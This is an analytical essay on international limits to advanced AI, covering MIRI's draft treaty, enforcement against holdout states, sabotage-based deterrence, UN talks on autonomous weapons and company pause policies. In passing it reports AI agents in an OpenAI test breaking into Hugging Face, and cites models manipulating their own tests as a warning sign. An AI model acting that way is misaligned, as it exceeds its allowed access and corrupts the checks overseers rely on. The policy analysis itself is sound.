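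The draft leaves one large gap by letting outsiders rent AI chips in member countries over the internet, although inspectors would monitor those chips for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on remote access as a possible extra step. The post also proposes banning imports of outsiders' AI services so that they can't undercut members' firms. No article of the draft contains such a ban, so drafters who wanted to counter this commercial threat would have to add one.

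### What a country gets for joining

MIRI's post proposes giving countries that join access to the coalition's computing clusters, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. The draft treaty includes only part of this. Only members of its Executive Council, at first the United States and China, pay for the regular budget, which largely addresses the concern about costs to small countries. Members may also own large clusters of chips if they keep them in monitored sites. But no article requires rich members to share their computers with poor ones, so a country that joins would be allowed to buy chips but might not be able to afford them.

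In return, a country that joins accepts a good deal of foreign control. India, for example, would need the approval of an American and a Chinese inspector to train a medium-sized language model. The two founding powers could also amend the agreement for all members on their own. Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power as realistic, and it would speed up decisions. But it also gives a proud middle power a reason to stay outside even if it doesn't want superintelligence.

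*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version of the draft, shares power more widely. It appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. This version's council has 15 members, ten of them elected, and an amendment fails if any party votes against it. These terms would probably attract more countries, but they would also let a single party block an urgent change to the treaty.

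Taiwan needs a special arrangement, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues propose that it follow an AI treaty without joining, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan considers itself bound by that treaty's principles and accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

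### Keeping researchers from helping outsiders

Article VIII forbids members from assisting prohibited research anywhere, whether by funding, hosting, teaching, publishing or supplying tools. The ban is broad because a project can span several countries. A company in one country could hire an engineer in another to operate chips in a third, and each government would be responsible for stopping the part within its borders.

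According to MIRI's post, researchers should know that they risk arrest even if they move to a non-party state. The draft is less clear on this point. It requires members to punish "domestic researchers and organizations" and prevent banned research within their jurisdiction, but those duties may not cover researchers who have emigrated. A state can usually make laws for its citizens abroad, but it can't arrest them there, and a non-party state that has just recruited them is unlikely to hand them over.

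Paying researchers to do other work may work better. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre in Moscow paid weapons scientists to do peaceful research, and MIRI wants similar jobs for former AI developers. Its draft treaty cites the centre as a precedent but does not create such a programme. The programme would be expensive, because frontier AI researchers earn far more than Soviet physicists did, but it would cost much less than a data centre.

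The post proposes asylum for whistleblowers, including people who reveal a dangerous project in a country outside the agreement. This could be valuable, because the coalition cannot force an outsider to accept inspections. The post also lists "challenge inspections", which require a government to open a suspected site within 24 hours, as a tool against any project. But this rule can bind only members, so an outsider could refuse a request to let inspectors in.

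### Protective actions

If an outsider goes ahead anyway, Article XII sets out what members may do. They should normally begin with trade sanctions, freezing assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, or there is no time for them, any member may take "protective actions": sabotage by hacking, seizing chips, or bombing the facilities. (MIRI's post counts sanctions as the first protective action, whereas in the draft they come before it.)

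The article also requires any use of force to be necessary and proportionate, and to spare civilians where practical. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop. It may not annex territory or use the threat as an excuse to overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, but a country outside the agreement has made no such promise and could treat the attack as the start of a war.

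One weakness of the safeguards is that the attacker judges the evidence, and the Executive Council reviews the attack only afterwards. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. In the book's version, a majority of the 15 members could condemn an attack, which is a better check.

The other weakness is that an outsider can become a target by doing very little. Article II treats unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A country that trained a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than DeepSeek-V3 took, could therefore meet the draft's test for hostile intent. Bombing the country would hardly be proportionate, but a government that wanted to attack it could use the training run as a pretext.

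### Leaving because an outsider is catching up

If these measures fail, a member may want to leave and build more advanced AI itself. The draft treaties by Finke and by Scher and colleagues both allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, but on very different terms.

| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 4 months | 12 months |
| The leaver's AI chips | No special rule | It must give up its large clusters or disable them |
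| After it leaves | No special rule | Members may use force if it works towards superintelligence |
| Length of the agreement | 5 years, then a 2-year extension or an end if members cannot agree on conditions for relaxing the limits | Unlimited |

Finke derives the four-month notice period from a scenario in which a country that was far behind gets enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, but developers have built one frontier facility in about four. A member that gave notice when construction started would therefore be free to act by the time the data centre could be ready. If the member detected the construction two months late, the outsider could start training two months before the member was free to respond. That delay is probably tolerable, since the member already has data centres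 and better models.

A four-month notice period is short but not unusual. About 28 percent of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites had shorter ones. Finke also assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power. If they tracked chips well, they would see the danger earlier and could accept a longer notice period.

If a treaty required 12 months' notice to leave, a member facing an outsider two years behind would have to decide at least a year before the outsider caught up. But the length of notice hardly matters under the terms that Scher and colleagues propose, because leaving would not help the member race. It would have to surrender the chips and chipmaking machines it needed to do so, and other members could attack it for trying.

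This requirement closes a loophole in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose withdrawal clause did not require North Korea to give up its reactor. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it goes beyond anything they found in earlier treaties. It would be very hard to enforce against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. If the United States left, China could hardly make it hand over several million chips. The draft's commentary suggests stronger measures, such as switches that let each power permanently shut down the other's clusters, but the draft itself omits them.

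The two proposals differ because they make different assumptions about how members may respond to an outsider. Finke assumes that members are held together mainly by reputation and can't stop an outsider. The freedom to leave is then valuable insurance, and a government without it might cheat or never join. Scher and colleagues expect a determined coalition to stop any outsider. On that assumption, a member that leaves to race is another dangerous project, with far more chips than the outsider it fears.

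I think the stricter terms fit the agreement's purpose better, but only if the coalition can deny chips to outsiders. If it cannot, a government that accepts those terms gives up its own programme while someone else finishes theirs. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

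Finke would omit the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington naval treaty and the disputes over later withdrawals. The naval treaty is an odd precedent, because it let a party leave on two years' notice without giving a reason, and Japan left. Omitting the clause would also be risky, because a capable outsider could emerge later, and members could then leave only by pleading changed circumstances, which is slow and uncertain.

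Neither proposal has an escalator clause like the one in the 1936 naval treaty, which kept some restraint on battleships. A similar clause for AI might preserve some restraint at first, but each increase in the limits would bring members closer to the AI they had agreed not to build.

### Whether force against an outsider is lawful

Article XII bases the right to use force on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but far fewer accept a right to destroy something that may become dangerous later. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

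The agreement cannot create the missing right, because a treaty does not bind a state that never consented to it, and the UN Charter overrides treaties that conflict with it. A state outside the agreement cannot violate the draft's articles, although Article XII refers to activities "in violation of" them. *If Anyone Builds It* offers a draft with almost the same article and states that its writers are "not well-versed in international law".

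Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence could develop so quickly, and do so much damage, that self-defence has to begin early. They point to the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the strikes on Iran in 2025. These cases show that powerful states sometimes attack weapons programmes, but not that such attacks are legal. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) instead compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance, like those that former rivals have formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison explains why the United States and China might cooperate, but an alliance has no wider right of self-defence than its members do.

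The Security Council can lawfully authorise force against a threat to peace, even if nobody has attacked yet. If all five permanent members joined the agreement, none would have an obvious reason to veto action against an outsider. The draft lists an appeal to the council among the steps before force but lets members skip it in an emergency. Requiring the council's approval outside emergencies would make the agreement easier to defend and easier for governments that care about the UN Charter to join. But if a permanent member such as Russia stayed outside, it could veto any action against itself.

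### Threatening a country with nuclear weapons

A threat to use force may not be believable, even if using force would be lawful. The United States decided against bombing North Korea's reactor even in 1994, twelve years before the country's first nuclear test. Now that the country has nuclear weapons, its leaders might reasonably doubt that anyone would start a nuclear war over a data centre.

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaders do not seek their own destruction. North Korea broke international rules to get nuclear weapons but has never used them, because it would not survive a nuclear war. If its leaders understood that superintelligence would kill them too, they would want a treaty. If they did not understand this, they would still face a coalition that believed its own survival was at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares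 accept that enforcement could lead to war, and think that saving humanity would justify it.

The first half of this reply depends on nearly everyone being convinced that building superintelligence is suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a state might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of death. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent. That is much closer to this gamble than to certain death, so a reckless leader who understood the experts correctly could still be tempted.

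The second half depends on how likely the holdout is to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its project has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000. Bombing would stop the project but carry a 10 percent risk of a nuclear war with a loss of 300. The members would expect to lose 50 by waiting and 30 by attacking, so the threat is believable. If a chip shortage cuts the project's chance of causing a catastrophe to 1 percent, the expected loss from waiting falls to 10, and the threat is no longer believable.

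North Korea is much more like the second case. The coalition probably couldn't frighten it by threatening air strikes, but it might not need to. It could intercept smuggled chips or hack a data centre, which would be safer than an air strike. China kept trading with North Korea during its nuclear programme, but it would have a stronger reason to enforce an embargo if it thought its own survival depended on doing so.

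### Whether the coalition would notice in time

A coalition can only stop a project it knows about. Scher and colleagues estimate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the banned threshold, and how hard each would be to find. The table adds each cluster's cost, at about $31,000 per H100 chip, and the time it would need for a run a thousand times larger.

| H100 chips | Cost | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Finding the cluster |
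|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 3 hours | 117 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 1.2 days | 3.2 years | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 12 days | 32 years | Uncertain |
| 100 | $3.1 million | 117 days | 320 years | May be quite difficult |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could pass the legal limit in less than two weeks, probably before anyone outside the country knew it existed. But building superintelligence is much harder than passing the limit. If it still takes a very large amount of computation, a country outside the treaty would need a site big enough to see from space, with electrical substations and a lot of waste heat. Burying the power lines would not help much, because satellites could watch the digging.

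These estimates partly cover members, who must report their clusters and admit inspectors. To monitor an outsider, the coalition would have to rely on satellites, spies, defectors and chip companies' sales records. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters, which use about as much power as large data centres, to check that nobody has secretly converted them. An outsider could refuse these visits, and satellite pictures might not show whether a smelter had been converted.

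The bigger worry is that a discovery could make small clusters dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery by an outsider might come without warning. The draft lets the head of its technical body tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, but this helps only if the coalition learns of the discovery, and the tighter limits bind only its members.

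Detection is therefore likely to work against a country that seeks a decisive lead by building more data centres, but it would probably be much less reliable against one that finds a method needing less computing power. Finding such a method would take exceptional researchers as well as luck, so the rules on hiring and publishing may matter as much as satellite monitoring.

### Deterrence by sabotage, without a treaty

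In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that does not depend on anyone joining a treaty. They argued that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that this threat would deter states from trying. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rivals could begin with spying, go on to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres.

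The idea applies equally to members and outsiders, and nobody has to consent to it. Its supporters argue that it describes a situation that already exists, since great powers can attack each other's data centres. They also argue that the shared danger could lead these powers to agree on inspections.

Critics at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons, according to the Longterm Wiki. They worry that rivals could not see a project's progress, that nobody has defined what would trigger an attack, and that sabotage could escalate into war. A state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which it can hardly miss, but it would have to act against a rival's AI project before the project was finished, using uncertain intelligence about software. It might start a war over a false alarm, but would lose if it waited too long.

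Sabotage also does less lasting damage than a nuclear strike. On Finke's figures, a country could rebuild a large data centre in 4 to 12 months if it had the chips, and a copy of the model might survive elsewhere. The saboteur would have to keep attacking while the victim learned to hide its work. Sabotage may still be enough to stop a weak outsider, but it is much less promising against the United States or China, which could retaliate and which few other countries could seriously threaten.

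Middle powers might do better as a group. In a LessWrong post, eva b proposes that they form a coalition to deter anyone, including superpowers, from building superintelligence. The coalition could use MIRI's rules to inspect its own members. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea joined, it could cut off supplies of chipmaking machines and memory chips. But the United States could pressure members one at a time by threatening their trade or security, and it already has most of the world's AI chips.

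## AI agreements the leading powers have not joined

The United States, China and Russia have stayed out of many of the AI agreements that other states have made, and the governments that most want limits on AI rarely build the most advanced systems. By contrast, every major power belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the outsider its members fear most is poor and isolated.

Nearly all of these agreements are non-binding declarations. A country that refuses to sign one is therefore not yet a treaty holdout, but its refusal gives some idea of whether it would join a treaty later.

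### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch (2024) accused India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting this rule to prevent progress.

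No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, where large majorities support limits on autonomous weapons. In 2023, India and Russia were among five countries that voted against a resolution on these weapons in the assembly's disarmament committee, while China, Iran, Israel and North Korea abstained, Computer Weekly reported. The committee passed another resolution by 161 votes to 3 in 2024. In November 2025 the vote was 156 to 5, with eight abstentions, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a report by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The United States, which had supported the earlier resolutions, joined Russia in voting against this one. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for the latest resolution.

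A vote for a resolution commits a government to very little. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding treaty and about a dozen that oppose one. But in August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) could name only 66 parties to the CCW, just over half of the total, that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text then under discussion.

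A group of government experts finished that text in early September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The *Washington Post* later reported that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of several safeguards (IANS, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, 2026). A summary of the report by China's state news agency Xinhua gives the details (谭, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, 2026). The deleted passages required weapons to work predictably and reliably, and required people to review targets chosen by AI before an attack. The changes came in a closed session on the last day. The two powers each had about ten lawyers working on the text, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and small delegations could not keep up.

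Some of the deleted safeguards resembled the Pentagon's 2023 rules for autonomous weapons. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise those rules within 90 days, and it had not published a new version by late September. The American diplomats may therefore have been trying to avoid an international commitment to safeguards that their government was about to drop from its own rules.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

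The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with a draft protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed the slower plan.

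Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the talks on AI weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the plan was then weakened. By Thursday evening, all its main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday night, the majority gave up the word "protocol", and with it the presumption that the result would be binding. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three.

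The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, and to decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The president has a point, since the experts will at least draft a text. But Russia and the United States will each still be able to veto a binding protocol in 2028.

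Løvold thinks that governments serious about limits will have to pursue them elsewhere. The supporters of the Ottawa landmine convention did this, but five European members have since left the convention, which makes the precedent less encouraging.

### The reasons governments give

The United States and Russia both oppose binding rules, but neither publicly blames the other for doing so. At the November conference the United States said it preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. India has called a binding treaty premature.

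The American objection also goes beyond weapons. In November 2025 the United States voted against a mild UN resolution on military AI, which asked states to study the dangers and hold a three-day meeting. A UN committee passed it by 166 votes to 5, with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voting against. The United States said the text risked leading to a "global governance regime" with "centralized control over a critical technology" (quoted in Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier, under President Biden.

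China has said since 2018 that it favours banning some autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover little an army would want. In a 2022 paper, for example, China described the unacceptable weapons as ones that, among other conditions, nobody can switch off once they have started.

Governments' advisers cite rivals more openly than governments do in their UN speeches. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, advised the United States not to support a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because Russia and China would probably not keep their promises. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters in February 2026 that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to constrain themselves against adversaries. Nigeria's defence minister, General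 Christopher Musa, supports new rules but wants them to assure states that "restraint will not undermine their legitimate security interests", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

How much a treaty would weaken its members militarily depends on what it forbids. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish its attack alone has an advantage. A member that gave up all such drones would be at a disadvantage against Russia. But most proposals are narrower. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control. That would still allow an army to shoot down incoming drones automatically, and possibly to attack tanks the same way. Members would then have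 less reason to match a Russian weapon that targets soldiers, though some of them fear attacks by small groups of infantry, against which they could not use autonomous weapons.

### Declarations on military AI

Governments have also made voluntary promises at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. The hosts had not invited Russia. About as many countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of 20 principles, and the United States and China were not among them.

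Support may have fallen partly because the texts became more specific. American policy had also changed. Under Biden, the United States had launched its own declaration on the military use of AI and persuaded more than 50 countries to endorse it, though China and Russia did not. Reuters reported that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe also made some countries hesitate in A Coruña.

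The principles would have placed little burden on the signatories, since they were voluntary and allowed countries to go on developing AI weapons. Germany, France, Britain and Ukraine could therefore endorse them without waiting for Russia to do so, even though Ukraine was at war with Russia.

### Control of frontier models

There is no equivalent of the CCW for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. In November 2023 the United States, China and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that such systems could cause catastrophic harm but set no limits on them. The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement of the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, although China signed it.

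On 21 September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a declaration that AI must stay under human control. Neither the United States nor China signed it. Aguirre (2026) reports in *Statement* that on 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He welcomed that week's calls for restraint but wanted governments to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and bar unsafe companies from their markets.

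The 22 could bar companies from their markets without American or Chinese consent. Limiting their own research would achieve much less, because American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. In Schelling's terms, no number of countries like Finland and Norway could make a limit on frontier AI worthwhile if the United States and China ignored it. The 22 also have little to gain by abandoning their restraint, since few of them could build a frontier model.

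China has founded its own AI organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). They include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries. The United States is not a member. China says the organisation will promote international cooperation and global governance of AI.

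Membership of the Shanghai organisation is poor evidence that a country wants limits on AI. Four months after signing, Brazil helped lead the push for a treaty on autonomous weapons, while Russia did the most to stop it. The organisation gives China a group of partners that might one day accept common rules, but it could also become a rival bloc whose members would find it harder to join an American-led agreement.

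The table shows which powers supported the main declarations and joined the Shanghai organisation.

| Agreement | Countries | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | No |
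| Military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | No | No | No |
| Shanghai organisation, July 2026 | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Call for control, September 2026 | 22 | No | No | No |

### What the United States and China say they agreed

The United States and China have been more willing to talk to each other than to join agreements led by others. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later the United States voted against a UN resolution that asked nuclear-armed states to ensure much the same thing. The resolution passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

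In July 2026 the head of the UN's disarmament research institute urged the United States and China to start a pragmatic dialogue on military AI (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). After a summit between Trump and Xi in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on "super intelligence" and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could be useful even without limits on AI, because a government whose networks were attacked by a runaway AI system might otherwise blame its rival.

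The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not say what these were. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is close to the wording of the declaration China had not signed in September. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks contained this promise.

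If Bessent's account is right, the two governments privately accepted a principle similar to one that American diplomats had helped remove from the UN text in September. They may find it easier to make each other vague promises than to accept rules that a hundred other states could hold them to. Neither has said how it would check the other's military systems or agreed to limit the training of frontier models.

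### Cheating, catching up and the case for verified limits

Critics of a deal expect China to cheat, or to use negotiations to catch up with the United States. Talks alone would do little to help China catch up if the United States kept developing AI and controlling chip exports while they lasted. The United States would lose part of its lead only if it slowed down before China had accepted any limits, or sold China more chips to keep the talks going.

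The terms of a deal could also help China catch up without cheating. If the deal capped both countries at the level of the best American models, Chinese companies could legally keep advancing until they reached it. If it froze each country at its current level, China would have to accept being permanently behind the United States. Japan rejected a similar naval inferiority in the 1930s.

Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, reports that many American policymakers want a lead of up to two years before they negotiate. Like Anthropic, they expect China to be more willing to make a deal if it is further behind. Mahmood thinks history supports them, because powers have limited strategic weapons only when they were roughly equal or when the weaker one knew it could not win. Japan in 1922 and 1930 is an example of the second case. But the history is more mixed. In 1922 the United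 States gave up a building programme that could have given it the world's largest battle fleet, partly because Congress did not want to pay for the ships.

Waiting for a two-year lead is also risky, as estimates of the present lead range from three months to a year. The lead may never reach two years, and AI would become more powerful in the meantime. The one advantage of a longer lead is that it allows a longer pause in Gan's model.

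Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts the critics' premise in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Wagman writes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. But inspections can supply that confidence without trust. They need not be perfect, as long as cheating is likely enough to be discovered and the consequences of discovery are serious enough. Gan's model supports this, though its payoffs are invented.

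Wagman proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs instead of setting a permanent speed limit for AI. These would be signs such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying to manipulate their own tests, or an unusual jump in the use of chips. If the signs showed that dangerous abilities were arriving faster than safeguards, both countries would slow or stop specified kinds of development. This requires less of governments than a general pause, because neither gives up anything until the signs appear.

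Like the escalator clause in the 1936 naval treaty, the plan would change the limits after an agreed event, but it would tighten them rather than relax them. It shares the clause's main weakness, which is that a government may have to act on signs it cannot confirm. Many of Wagman's warning signs would appear inside a company's computers and would be easier to hide than a battleship. A government that was ahead would also be tempted to argue that the signs had not yet appeared.

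Even good inspections would cover only the countries that accepted them. International money-laundering rules have a similar weakness. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets them, uses a blacklist to warn banks about North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Countries that depend on foreign banks usually change their laws to stay off its lists, but North Korea has tolerated being blacklisted for more than a decade. Likewise, verified limits on the United States and China would not restrain a government that did not care about its reputation unless they came with control of the chip supply.

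### Companies face the same choice

AI companies reason about their competitors much as governments do. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards, even if that meant pausing. It dropped this promise in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Under the new policy, it would consider a delay if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

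This is the argument for defection applied to a company, and it has the same gap. A rival's progress is a reason to continue only if continuing reduces the danger more than the company's other options would, such as supporting regulation. Anthropic would answer that a company without a leading model has little influence on regulation. That may be true, but a company with a leading model also pressures everyone else to hurry. The old promise was also voluntary, so Anthropic could drop it without giving other companies the notice and explanation that a state gives its fellow members when it leaves a treaty.

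In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier". In early 2025 he had found the evidence of danger too weak, but he now pointed to the growing use of AI to develop AI and to an incident in the summer of 2026. During an OpenAI test, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Wagman, Amodei proposed action first within each company, then among companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including China.

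Later that month, leading AI companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It provides for internal safety controls, an oversight team and outside audits, but Mahmood points out that it is not legally binding. It gives companies little assurance that their competitors will hold back. Mahmood also suspects the companies of using the accord as cover for cutting expensive investment. A stricter private deal would be difficult because rivals that agree to limit what they produce may be breaking competition law. Companies therefore have good reason to want a government to set the limits.

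On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue, and Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The delay fits the February policy better than it fits a promise to pause whatever rivals do. Six weeks would use up a little under half of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured, so Anthropic could wait that long without much fear of being overtaken by Chinese developers, although its American competitors are closer. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.
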